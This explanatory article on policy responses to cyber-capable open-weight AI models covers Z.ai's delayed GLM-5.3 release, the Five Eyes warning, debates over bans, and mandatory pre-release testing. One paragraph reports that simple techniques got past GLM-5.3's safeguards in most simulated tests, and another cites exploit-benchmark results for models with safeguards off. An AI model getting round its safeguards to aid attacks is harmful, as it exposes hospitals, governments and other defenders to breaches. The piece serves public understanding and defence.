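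Z.ai showed more limited restraint by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but once the weights were public, it could enforce this only on its own service. It presented the release as a benefit to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield".

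The two-week delay gave partners time to test GLM-5.3 but very little time to protect anyone. In Xiao and colleagues' study, a typical Firefox fix took more than two weeks just to reach a release. The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards either. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai. jyn.dev mentions that interest but agrees with Anthropic's warning.

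### What governments have asked for

On 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, issued a joint warning about AI, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, install updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls and rehearse their response to a breach. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves.

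The agencies acknowledged that none of these steps was new. Uren reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep offensive AI abilities out of the wrong hands. The text does not go that far, because the agencies neither called for limits on models or methods nor ruled them out. Their advice makes sense either way, since better access controls would also have stopped many of the attacks that relied on weak passwords. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others signed an open letter calling on governments and technology companies to act.

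Reports in July suggested that some US officials wanted to go further and ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed such a ban, pointing out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban could also take a tool away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach. According to jyn.dev, a ban on hosting the weights would be almost as pointless, because copies would reappear on file-sharing sites.

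Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei also rejects the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and would use tests of each model to settle the question. Tests can measure what a model can do, but not how quickly maintainers will respond to what it finds.

Governments have already tried something close to this. The British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 after its launch on 16 July (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). At the time, Moonshot AI planned to release the weights by 27 July. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.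 Z.ai announced the much stronger GLM-5.3 in August, so a reassuring result for one open-weight model is weak evidence about the next. The tests were also voluntary, and Amodei acknowledges that a global requirement would need China's agreement.

jyn.dev's proposals concentrate on repairs instead of models. They include grants for security engineering, especially for hospitals and local governments, more frequent security tests for banks and power companies, and deadlines for fixing known flaws according to their risk. A deadline alone would not help an organisation that has no one to do the work, so jyn.dev would combine it with federal money for the fixes.
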